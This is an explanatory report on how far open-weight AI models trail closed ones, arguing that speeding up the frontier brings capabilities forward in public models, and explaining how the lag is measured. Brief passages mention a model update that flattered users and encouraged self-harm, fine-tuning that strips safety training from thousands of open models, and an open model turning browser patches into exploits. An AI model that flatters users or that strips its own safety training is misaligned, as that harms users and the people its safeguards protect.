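# The time lag between closed and open-weight AI models, and what it implies for speeding up the frontier

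## Open and closed models, and the argument from a fixed lag

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's own service, or that the developer has not released at all. For several years, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by some months. This lag matters to the current debate among AI companies and governments over how fast to advance the most capable systems, because once an open-weight model has a capability, the public has permanent access to it.

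### What a developer releases

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training adjusts them over an enormous body of data until the outputs become useful. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished model is a set of files, and anyone who has the files and enough computing power can run it without anything further from the company that made it.

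Some developers keep a model wholly private. Others offer it through an application such as a chatbot, or through an API, which lets other people's software send it requests. Some also let customers adjust the model through the API. In all these cases the weights stay on the developer's machines, and the model counts as closed. A model is open-weight once its weights can be downloaded, whatever else the developer withholds. Most developers withhold a lot. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the standard definition of "open source". The missing account makes little difference to the question of lag, since a downloaded copy runs just as well without it.

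At the end of 2026, most of the leading open-weight models come from China. They include the Kimi series from Beijing-based Moonshot AI, Z.ai's GLM, and models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The strongest American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the closed models. In a December 3 comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) gives composite scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis of 368 for Fable 5.2, 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 323 for Ergo. Some companies release both kinds of model. OpenAI, which sells closed models, released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight models since 2019.

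### What release permits, and what it removes

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to an outside company. A small firm can fine-tune the model, or train it further on a modest set of examples, for legal drafting or for a language that large companies neglect. Scientists can study its internal workings, and some safety research is impossible without that access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists these benefits alongside the risks, and has some standing on both because Z.ai co-wrote it. Open models can also save money, since users pay for computing power but usually not for the model itself. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60% of the price.

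Not everyone can run the largest open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. That is too many for a home computer to hold. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the very largest open-weight models to come mainly from people with money and technical skill. But this restriction does not last long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings from a research group that measures AI progress, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

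A developer gives up control when it publishes a model's weights. A company that serves a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for abuse and cut off offenders. After it publishes the weights, it can't see how people use their copies.

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the power to withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A hosting site can delete its copy of a model, which will stop many casual users, but anyone who kept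 the files can pass them on. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people adopt it.

Safeguards on open-weight models can also be removed. Developers often put filters around a model to catch dangerous requests and answers, but anyone who runs the model privately can leave the filters out. Developers also train models to refuse, but fine-tuning can undo that training. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A sturdier method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that this resists malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Results vary, though, and one attempt to apply such filtering to gpt-oss had no useful effect. Enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any known safeguard.

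These losses matter because open-weight models can do dangerous things. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes had been published as code but not yet delivered to users.

People still disagree about whether open release does more good than harm. In July 2026 Microsoft led a public letter, signed by 235 companies, which argued that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure and that outside researchers can find weaknesses and build safeguards (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Three days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, but that wide access could easily favour attackers over defenders, especially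 in biology. The argument from a fixed lag does not depend on who is right, because it is about when open models reach a given capability. Someone who thinks open release does more good than harm can accept every step and treat the conclusion as a reason to speed up the frontier.

### Frontier, lag and score gap

The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. The released frontier is the highest capability available to customers. The two can differ because companies often finish a model some time before they sell it. Public comparisons nearly always concern the released frontier, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

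Two cyclists on a mountain road can illustrate the other two terms. The leader passes a chapel at noon and the follower passes it three minutes later, so the lag is three minutes. At noon the riders are a kilometre apart, which corresponds to the score gap. One can change without the other. When the road steepens, both riders slow down, and the distance between them may shrink to 500 metres even though the follower still reaches every bend three minutes after the leader.

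The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. The score gap is the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same day. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score, so the lag at that level was about two months. The score gap on December 3 was 31 points. Raschka also gives a figure of 93 days for December 3, which adds the 29 days since Kimi's release to the 64.

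### The argument in four steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. Open-weight models follow the frontier. When a closed model reaches some level of capability, an open-weight model reaches it later.
2. They follow at a roughly constant interval.
3. The interval does not depend on how fast the frontier moves.
4. Therefore whatever brings a capability forward at the frontier brings it forward by the same amount of time in models that anyone can download and nobody can recall.

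Suppose the lag is six months. A company that would have reached some level of capability in June works harder and reaches it in March. The open-weight equivalent then arrives in September instead of December. By the same reasoning, a company that slows down by three months also delays the open-weight equivalent by three months.

This argument is a reconstruction, since several authors state parts of it but none sets out the whole. The first two premises appear almost word for word in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, where the blogger Scott Alexander says that closed models have been about six months ahead of open ones for several years and that he expects this to continue. He finds this reassuring, because if closed models are safe and open ones are not, there will be six months to prepare. Epoch AI's researchers drew a similar lesson in 2024. TIME reported that they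 described the lag as a window in which policymakers and laboratories could assess a capability before it became openly available. Neither discusses how speeding up the frontier would affect the date on which the window closes.

The reverse argument, that slowing closed models would also slow open ones, is easier to find. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of July 2026 from more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The usual objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the US. The newsletter essay *America First* points out that this objection is hard to reconcile with another common claim, that Chinese developers make progress largely by copying American models. If they do, slowing American models would probably slow open models everywhere, even without a treaty.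 The essay calls this speculation, and not especially well grounded. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei comes close to arguing that speeding up the frontier speeds up open models, conceding that for a safety-minded company "being ahead also accelerates the field". But he is referring to the industry as a whole and does not apply the remark to open-weight models in particular.

### Why the third premise carries the weight

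The first premise has good historical support. *Are Open Models Catching Up*, by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, describes several times when open models narrowed the gap. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 began far behind OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, with about 40 points to 76 on a combined score. The first open-weight model to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo was Llama 3.1, in July 2024. By that December, DeepSeek V3 was within a point and a half of GPT-4o. The pattern may not continue, because a developer that catches up must also choose to release its model's weights, and a government could forbid that. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier predicted that open models would fall much further behind once the leading laboratories stopped publishing their methods. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI*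 quotes his prediction and answers that the gap seemed, if anything, to be closing.

The second premise is less exact, since recent estimates of the lag range from about three to ten months. But the conclusion doesn't require a constant lag. If the lag varies between four and eight months for reasons unrelated to the speed of the frontier, a three-month speed-up still brings open-weight models forward by three months on average. The argument weakens if the lag grows *because* the frontier has sped up, which the third premise rules out.

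Past release dates alone cannot establish the third premise. Unlike the first two, which describe when models arrived, it concerns when they would have arrived had the frontier moved at a different speed. The cyclists who stayed three minutes apart all morning show the difficulty, because their constant lag could have either of two explanations. They may be riders of similar strength, one of whom set off later. In that case, if the leader now sprints, the lag grows and the follower reaches the summit exactly when he would have anyway. Or the leader may be clearing the road of branches left by a storm. Then the follower's progress depends on the leader's, and a faster leader means an earlier arrival for both.

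Open-weight developers resemble both kinds of follower. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei stresses distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which he thinks can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. A developer that depends on distillation can learn from a better closed model as soon as it goes on sale. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, however, Anson Ho doubts that copying is enough to keep a poorer laboratory level. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (another name for Z.ai) still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which would be odd if they could copy the results from others. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also notes that closed developers frequently adopt techniques from open-weight models. To the extent that the followers rely on their own experiments,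 chips and staff, a faster frontier lengthens the lag without changing the date of the next open-weight model.

A mixture of the two seems more likely than either extreme, in which case a three-month gain at the frontier would bring open-weight models forward by between zero and three months. *America First* ends by asking for the missing number, the share of each non-American release that derives from the public capabilities of American models. The restriction to public capabilities matters because nobody can distil a model they cannot query. A company that speeds up its private research but holds back its releases may therefore do little to speed up its followers until it sells access to the resulting models.

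While the frontier advanced at a fairly even pace, the third premise made little practical difference and could hardly be checked. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and called for companies to slow down. The acceleration makes it possible to test the premise by watching whether open-weight models speed up too or fall further behind.

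## The arithmetic of a fixed delay

Together, the second and third premises amount to one equation, the fixed-delay rule:

O(t) = F(t − τ)

Here t is the date, F(t) is the frontier's score on that date, O(t) is the score of the best open-weight model, and τ (tau) is the lag. If τ is six months, the best open-weight model in December scores what the frontier scored in June. The rule treats τ as a constant. Other rules, such as one in which open-weight models improve at their own pace, give different answers when the frontier changes speed.

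Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, used the equation A(t) = T(t − w) to describe how businesses take up new techniques. T is the level of technology available in principle, A is the level in use, and w is the delay, which they expected to be shorter where managers were better educated. They showed that if T grows at a steady rate, A grows at the same rate, however long the delay.

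### Speed, gap and arrival date

Differentiating both sides of the rule gives O′(t) = F′(t − τ), where the prime denotes the rate of improvement in points per year. Open-weight models therefore improve at the rate the frontier did τ earlier. If the lag is six months and closed models suddenly start to improve faster, open-weight models continue at the old rate for six months and then speed up by the same amount.

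The score gap is F(t) − O(t), which under the rule equals F(t) − F(t − τ). That is the ground the frontier has covered during the last τ months, so the gap is the frontier's average speed over those months multiplied by their number:

score gap ≈ frontier speed × τ

Epoch AI's measurements roughly fit this. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between closed and open-weight models, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The average lag was six months, counting an open-weight model as caught up only when it scored strictly higher than the closed one. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the frontier gained 15.5 points a year between April 2024 and the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. At that rate, the frontier would gain 7.7 points in six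 months.

Epoch AI's headline figure for the lag is four months, which would imply a gap of only about 5 points. It comes from a looser test, in which an open-weight model has caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. The 8-point gap is a plain difference in scores, so the six-month figure is the right comparison.

The multiplication is less accurate for any single day, because models come out one at a time and the frontier rises in steps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151 points in Epoch AI's September data. The frontier had passed that score five months earlier with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and was about seven and a half points above Kimi when Kimi came out. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap rose to nearly 11 points although the lag had grown by only three days.

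The argument about speeding up the frontier depends on dates of arrival. Let T_frontier(C) be the date on which the frontier first reaches some level of capability C. Under the rule, open-weight models reach C once F(t − τ) does, which happens τ later:

T_open(C) = T_frontier(C) + τ

Suppose extra effort brings the frontier date forward by Δ. The open date becomes T_frontier(C) − Δ + τ, exactly Δ earlier than before. Because the lag cancels out, people who think open-weight models are three months behind and people who think they are ten months behind should agree on how far a speed-up moves the open date, provided both expect the lag to stay the same. Under this equation, only delaying the frontier or lengthening the lag can postpone the open date.

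### A frontier that doubles its speed

In round numbers close to Epoch AI's, the frontier gains 16 points a year and the lag is six months, so the score gap is 8 points. Suppose the frontier's speed doubles to 32 points a year at month 0 and stays there. Epoch AI estimates that a similar speedup happened around April 2024, when frontier speed rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a factor of 1.85 (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1).

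The table counts all scores from the frontier's position at month 0.

| Month | Frontier | Best open-weight model | Score gap | Best open-weight model without the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −8 | 8 | −8 |
| 3 | 8 | −4 | 12 | −4 |
| 6 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 9 | 24 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| 12 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 15 | 40 | 24 | 16 | 12 |

For the first six months, the speed-up does not affect open-weight models, which are still reaching levels that the frontier reached before month 0. The gap widens during this time because only closed models have sped up. From month 6, both gain 32 points a year, and the gap stays at 16 points.

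If a capability requires a score 24 points above the starting frontier, closed models would have reached it in month 18 at the old speed, and open-weight models in month 24. After the doubling, closed models reach it in month 9 and open-weight models in month 15. Both dates are nine months earlier, and the gap between them is still six months.

The nine-month gain applies only to that capability level. A capability 8 points above the starting frontier arrives three months early in both kinds of model, and one 48 points above it arrives 18 months early. Under the fixed-delay rule, speeding up the frontier does not change when open models gain capabilities that closed models already had at month 0.

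At month 15, the lead in months is unchanged, the lead in points has doubled, and open-weight models are arriving sooner. On a graph of scores against time, the lead in months is the horizontal distance between the two curves, which stays at six months, and the lead in points is the vertical distance. Both curves are now twice as steep, so the same horizontal distance corresponds to twice the vertical distance.

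The claim that open-weight models are arriving sooner involves a different comparison, between the actual open-weight curve and the one those models would have followed if the frontier had kept to its old speed. The second curve is the last column of the table, and nobody can observe it outside a worked example. In the example, dangerous capabilities become public sooner. The preparation time, in which a capability exists in closed models but not yet in open-weight ones, is still six months, but it starts and ends nine months earlier. Someone following a public leaderboard would see the gap grow from 8 points to 16 and might reasonably conclude that open-weight models were falling behind and that dangerous capabilities would take longer to become public.

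A temporary speed-up is even harder to detect afterwards. Suppose the frontier moves at double speed for three months and then returns to 16 points a year. The gap rises from 8 points to 12, stays there until month 6, and is back at 8 by month 9. The lag never changes. From month 9 onwards, measuring the lag or the gap would not reveal the burst, but every later level comes three months earlier, in open-weight models as well as closed ones. For example, a capability 24 points above the frontier's starting level reaches the public in month 21 instead of month 24.

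A slowdown produces the opposite illusion. If frontier speed halves to 8 points a year, the gap shrinks from 8 points to 4 over six months, and open-weight models appear to be catching up. They are still six months behind, and they now reach the capability 24 points above the starting frontier in month 42. If the frontier stops altogether, they draw level after exactly six months, because under this rule they reach every level six months after the frontier does.

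These two intervals need not be equal. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a model of how two rival powers might agree to pause AI development, distinguishes "calendar lag" from catch-up time. In an illustrative scenario, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. The follower initially gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's advances, and it loses that source as the gap closes.

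### Points depend on the scale

The statement that the gap "doubled" is weaker than it looks, because it depends on how the scale spaces its points. The essay *General capability* compares the ECI with IQ, because modelling assumptions set the intervals on both, and going from 85 to 100 in IQ is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. Stretching or squeezing the scale changes the number of points between the best open-weight model and the frontier, but as long as the models stay in the same order, their arrival dates still show that the best open-weight model matches the frontier of six months ago.

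METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete about half the time, based on how long the task would take a person. This length grows exponentially, so a constant lag produces a constant ratio between closed and open-weight models. Mozilla fitted METR's data and found a lag of about 4.4 months, with task length in closed models doubling every 5.5 months. The leading closed model is therefore ahead by a factor of 2 to the power 4.4/5.5, or 1.74. When it can complete 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model can complete tasks of about 7 hours, a gap of 5 hours. If the lag and doubling time both hold for another 5.5 months, the figures become 24 and 14 hours, and the gap doubles to 10 hours.

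### When the lag itself changes

Real lags move, so τ should be allowed to depend on the date. The equation becomes O(t) = F(t − τ(t)), and the chain rule gives:

O′(t) = F′(t − τ)(1 − τ′)

The new term, τ′, is the number of months by which the lag grows each month. If τ′ is 1/4, then each month open-weight models advance through only three-quarters of a month of the frontier's past, so they improve at three-quarters of the speed the frontier had when it passed through the same levels.

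O′ is zero between two open-weight releases. If the frontier was rising steadily when it was at that level, τ′ must be 1, so the lag grows by a day each day. This is why the lag that Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro kept growing after its release. On a rising frontier, τ′ can't exceed 1, because that would require the best open-weight score to fall, and nobody can withdraw a published model. Over several releases, the jumps at each release average out, and τ′ describes the trend.

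The next table shows how a changing lag affects a speed-up, using the capability 24 points up, which open-weight models would have reached in month 24 without the speed-up. As before, the frontier doubles its speed at month 0. The lag starts to change at month 6, when the faster progress first reaches open-weight models.

| Change in lag per month | Speed of open-weight models (points a year) | Month of open-weight arrival | Lag on arrival (months) | Months gained |
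|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 16 | 24 | 15 | 0 |
| +0.25 | 24 | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| 0 | 32 | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| −0.25 | 40 | 13.2 | 4.2 | 10.8 |

If the lag grows by half a month every month, it cancels the whole speed-up for open-weight models, which continue to improve at 16 points a year as though closed models had never accelerated. If it grows by a quarter of a month, the lag on arrival is nine months instead of six, and the public gets the capability six months early instead of nine. If the lag shrinks, the capability arrives almost eleven months early. In every row, the months gained are nine minus the months added to the lag. A shrinking lag can add at most six months to the gain, because at a lag of zero open-weight models have caught up with the frontier. Open-weight and closed models would then both reach the capability in month 9.

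The formula can also be solved for the change in the lag, given observed speeds. Mozilla reports that task length doubles every 3.9 months in open-weight models, against 5.5 months in closed ones. On a logarithmic scale, open-weight models are therefore improving 1.41 times as fast, which makes τ′ about −0.41. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months would disappear in eleven months. This is a reason to be wary of the extrapolation, and Epoch AI's data point the opposite way, with the average lag on the ECI rising from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026.

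There are also theoretical reasons to expect the lag to change with the frontier's speed. Nelson and Phelps called their own fixed-delay model "not altogether satisfactory" because they thought the delay should depend on how profitable the unused techniques were. By this reasoning, a faster frontier would shorten the lag because it gives followers more unused techniques to adopt. But followers who rely mainly on their own research would fall further behind.

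A longer lag reduces the effect of a speed-up only if the speed-up caused it. Suppose that new export controls on chips would have lengthened the lag from six months to nine in any case. Without the speed-up, open-weight models would then have reached the capability 24 points up in month 27. With the speed-up they reach it in month 18, still a gain of nine months. But someone who saw only that the frontier had accelerated and the lag had grown could easily conclude that the longer lag had cancelled a third of the speed-up's effect.

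## How a lag in months is calculated

Measuring the lag between closed and open-weight models requires putting them on a common scale and deciding what counts as a match. Reasonable people make these choices differently, which can change the estimate by several months.

### One scale for many tests

Most measurements start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark is useful only for a limited period. Once the best models get nearly everything right, their scores are too close to rank them, and almost every model of 2023 would have scored zero on a test hard enough for the models of 2026. Developers also rarely run all the same tests. The ECI handles both problems with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams.

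Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the approach. Every model has a capability C. Every benchmark has a difficulty D, measured on the same scale, and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Scores should rise with capability along an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%.

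The formula can compare two models that took different benchmarks if a third model took both. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and model X scores 80% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. By the formula, X is 14 points above the easy benchmark and 14 points below the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 28 points above the easy one. Model Y took only the easy benchmark, and model Z took only the hard one. Each scored 50%, which puts it level with the benchmark it took, so Z is 28 points more capable than Y.

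To build the real index, a computer does this for all models and benchmarks at once, searching for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairings. They left out any model with results on fewer than four benchmarks. They also gave the computer no release dates, so the scale is not based on any assumption that newer models are better or that open-weight models trail.

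The slope describes how sharply a benchmark separates models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML only 0.08. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML.

One number can't describe a model fully. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on a coding benchmark, while several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Still, the predictions were fairly good, accounting for about 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Because the method uses average scores on whole benchmarks instead of answers to single questions, a benchmark split into two similar halves would count twice.

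### What a point means

The formula depends only on differences between C and D, so its predictions would stay the same if every model and every benchmark gained ten points. They would also stay the same if all the distances doubled and all the slopes halved. Epoch AI therefore has to fix two positions by hand, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

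A score such as 151 therefore has meaning only when compared with other scores. Each extra point multiplies a model's ratio of right answers to wrong ones by e^α, which is about 1.23 on ARC-AGI and 1.08 on WeirdML, so the same gap in score produces a larger gap in accuracy on ARC-AGI. For example, if one model is 4 points above a benchmark's difficulty and another is 4 points below, they should score about 70% and 30% on ARC-AGI, but about 58% and 42% on WeirdML.

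When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's task length. At that rate, a lead of 8 points means completing tasks three times as long. This conversion is rough, and Mozilla's fit to METR's own results put closed models' lead at a factor of only 1.74.

Existing scores also change, because Epoch AI refits the whole index with each new batch of results. Kimi K2.6 was just under 8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro in the May 2026 data and nearly 11 behind in the September data, though neither model had changed. The lag in months changed less, because Kimi K2.6 scored between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in both datasets, and refitting the index doesn't affect release dates.

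### Epoch AI's calculation of May 2026

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI published the four-month estimate on May 29, 2026. It covers the 148 days from January 1 to May 28, and Epoch AI treats each day in the same way:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI among those available by that day.
2. Look back for the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than this open-weight model.
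3. Count the days from that date to the day in question.

The lag is the average of the 148 counts.

The word "significantly" is there because ECI scores are estimates. To see how far off they might be, Epoch AI uses the bootstrap. It draws benchmark scores at random from its collection until it has a new collection of the same size, in which some scores appear several times and others not at all. It then refits the index to the new collection, which gives each model a slightly different ECI, and repeats the process many times. If the open-weight model beats the closed one in at least 5% of the refits, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up.

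The comparison is paired, meaning that Epoch AI compares the two models within each refit. This removes the error that the two models share, and much of the error is common to all recent models. The upper limits for Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 all lie between 7.6 and 7.9 points above the central estimates, which suggests that a refit tends to move the whole group up or down together. Looking only at the overlap between intervals can therefore make two models seem harder to separate than they are, as with Kimi K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) and Gemini 3 Pro (150.8 to 161.4) in the May data.

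Kimi K2.6 also shows how much the 5% rule can matter. It came out on April 20 with an estimate of 151.6. GPT-5 was at 150, and Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, was at 153.5. By the estimates alone, the frontier was last at or below Kimi's level on November 17, five months earlier. If Kimi scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro in a tenth of the refits, Gemini would count as matched, and the date would move to December 10, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro. If Kimi also passed the 5% test against those two, the date would move to February 4, 2026, and the lag would be two and a half months.

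Averaging the lag over all the days gives Epoch AI's figure of four months, compared with six under the strict comparison of central estimates. To calculate the score gap, Epoch AI subtracts the open-weight score from the closed score on each day. The gap averages 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

### Choosing a criterion

The 5% rule resolves uncertainty in favor of open-weight models, so it suits a government or company that wants to know how soon the public *might* have a capability and would rather prepare too early than too late. The strict comparison is better for estimating when an open-weight model *probably* caught up. Someone who needs to be confident that an open-weight model has caught up could require it to win in 95% of the refits, which would give a lag longer than six months.

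For the argument about speeding up the frontier, it might seem that any criterion will do as long as nobody changes it halfway. In the simple equation the lag cancels out, whatever its length. But the 5% rule has a side effect when the frontier changes speed. In practice it forgives a shortfall of some number of points, m. If the frontier gains v points a month, forgiving m points takes m/v months off the lag:

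measured lag = strict lag − m/v

In the worked example from the last section, the frontier gains 16 points a year and the strict lag is six months. A measured lag of four months implies that the 5% rule allows a shortfall of about 2.7 points. If the frontier moves twice as fast and the strict lag stays at six months, the frontier gains those 2.7 points in one month instead of two. The measured lag rises to five months, though open-weight models still reach every level six months after the frontier does. Anyone using the 5% rule to test whether a faster frontier lengthens the lag would therefore see a small increase even if the fixed-delay rule held.

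More data can similarly increase the measured lag, even if no model changes. As Epoch AI collects more benchmark results, its estimates should become more precise, which will reduce the shortfall the rule allows.

Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models uses a different criterion, treating two models as equal if their scores are within one ECI point. At 16 points a year, one point is about three weeks of progress. By this criterion, the average lag since 2023 is seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models over nearly the same period was about three months, even though almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight. The difference in criteria is only part of the reason. Llama 3.1-405B, from the American company Meta, was also on a par with the best closed model for a time in 2024, which shortens the open-weight average but not the Chinese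 one.

That three-month estimate, from October 2025, is also a different kind of average from the May figure. Epoch AI plotted the best closed score and the best open-weight score over time, and measured the horizontal distance between the two lines at each ECI level. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. Averaging over levels gives every point on the scale equal weight, so a few months of rapid progress can count for more than a long period of little progress. The May figure averages over days, so each period counts in proportion to its length. The two methods give different results because the frontier doesn't rise steadily, so the increase from three months to four is partly due to the change of method.

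### Starting and stopping a clock

An analyst can also calculate a lag directly from the scores on a single benchmark, without a statistical model. The analyst picks score levels, say every five percentage points, and measures the time from when a closed model first crosses each level to when an open-weight model does. Each level that both have crossed gives one measurement of the lag, and the analyst can collect many measurements from different benchmarks.

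OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek released the open-weight R1 on January 20, 2025. If o1-preview was the first model to reach a given level and R1 was the first open-weight model to reach it, the lag at that level is 130 days, or 4.3 months. Raschka also puts R1 130 days behind, using scores from Artificial Analysis.

The procedure also works on a composite scale such as the ECI. The table shows the results for four ECI levels, calculated from Epoch AI's September 2026 scores.

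| ECI level | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | o1-preview and o1-mini, September 12, 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 20, 2025 | 130 |
| 140 | o1, December 17, 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated), May 28, 2025 | 162 |
| 145 | o3, April 16, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 6, 2025 | 204 |
| 160 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 23, 2026 | None by September 1, 2026 | At least 131 |

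A small difference in score can greatly change the lag in a single row. The original R1 scored 139.7, just below the 140 line. Had the line been at 139.5, R1 would have crossed it 34 days after o1, and the second row would show 34 days instead of 162. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 144.99 in September 2025, just short of the 145 line that Kimi K2 Thinking crossed five weeks later. Using many levels on many benchmarks evens out much of this chance variation.

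Missing results are a more serious problem. If nobody tested the first open-weight model that could have reached a level, the lag is measured to a later open-weight model and comes out too long. If the missing model is closed, the lag is measured from a later closed model and comes out too short. An analyst therefore has to judge whether both models in each pair were plausibly the first of their kind to reach the level, and discard the pair if not. The ECI partly avoids these judgements because it can place a model that has no result on a given test, though only if the model has results on enough others.

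Lucky results also bias the calculation. The first model to reach a given score often did slightly better than it would on a repeat of the test. This affects both closed and open-weight models, but if a benchmark's owners test more closed models, that group has more chances of reaching the score early by luck, which lengthens the calculated lag.

### Looking backward and looking forward

The 4.3 months between OpenAI's o1-preview and R1 can be treated as the lag at either model's release date. The backward-looking lag, in January 2025, was the time since the closed frontier had reached the level of the best open-weight model. The forward-looking lag, in September 2024, was the time open-weight models would take to match o1-preview, which nobody could have known then.

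People usually want the forward-looking lag, which is the time they have to prepare before open-weight models match what closed models can newly do. On September 1, 2026, no open-weight model had yet matched the level of 160 that GPT-5.5 Pro was first to reach, so the forward-looking lag for that level was known only to be at least 131 days.

Averaging the forward-looking lag over recent closed models that open-weight models have already matched would give too short an estimate, because it leaves out the models that are taking longer to match. The backward-looking lag avoids this problem because it assigns each interval to the date when the open-weight model arrived, and by then the interval is complete. Published estimates of the current lag, including Epoch AI's and Raschka's, are therefore backward-looking.

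The backward-looking figure is a good forecast only if the lag holds steady. Let b be the backward-looking lag today and f the forward-looking one. Open-weight models will reach today's frontier f months from now, and on that day the backward-looking lag will by definition be f. If the backward-looking lag grows by g months every month, it will by then have reached b + gf. Setting the two equal gives

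f = b + gf, so f = b / (1 − g)

If b is six months and the lag is not changing, f is also six months. If the lag grows by a quarter of a month each month (g = 0.25), f is eight months, so the public will wait two months longer than the current lag. If the lag shrinks at the same rate, f is 4.8 months. As g approaches 1, f grows without limit, because open-weight models have almost stopped improving.

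The current figure understates the preparation time when the lag is growing and overstates it when the lag is shrinking. This matters most when the frontier has just changed speed, because today's open-weight models were catching up with closed models from before the change. For example, an estimate from December 2026 is based on how long Moonshot took to match a model from September, so it can't establish how long anyone will take to match the models that Anthropic or OpenAI released in November.

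### Why the lag rises every day

For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched or exceeded its score. He uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index because the tests in the firm's better-known Intelligence Index change between versions. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that day is September 1, 2026, when Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. The lag is counted from that day to the present, so Kimi's rose from 64 days on release to 93 on December 3. The lag for Amazon's Ergo likewise rose from 175 days to 177 in the two days after its release.

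A graph of the lag therefore has a sawtooth shape, rising steadily between open-weight records and dropping suddenly at each one. By the central estimates in Epoch AI's May data, the best open-weight models on April 19, 2026 scored just under GPT-5, which was then 255 days old. Kimi K2.6 came out the next day and scored above GPT-5, which cut the lag to 153 days.

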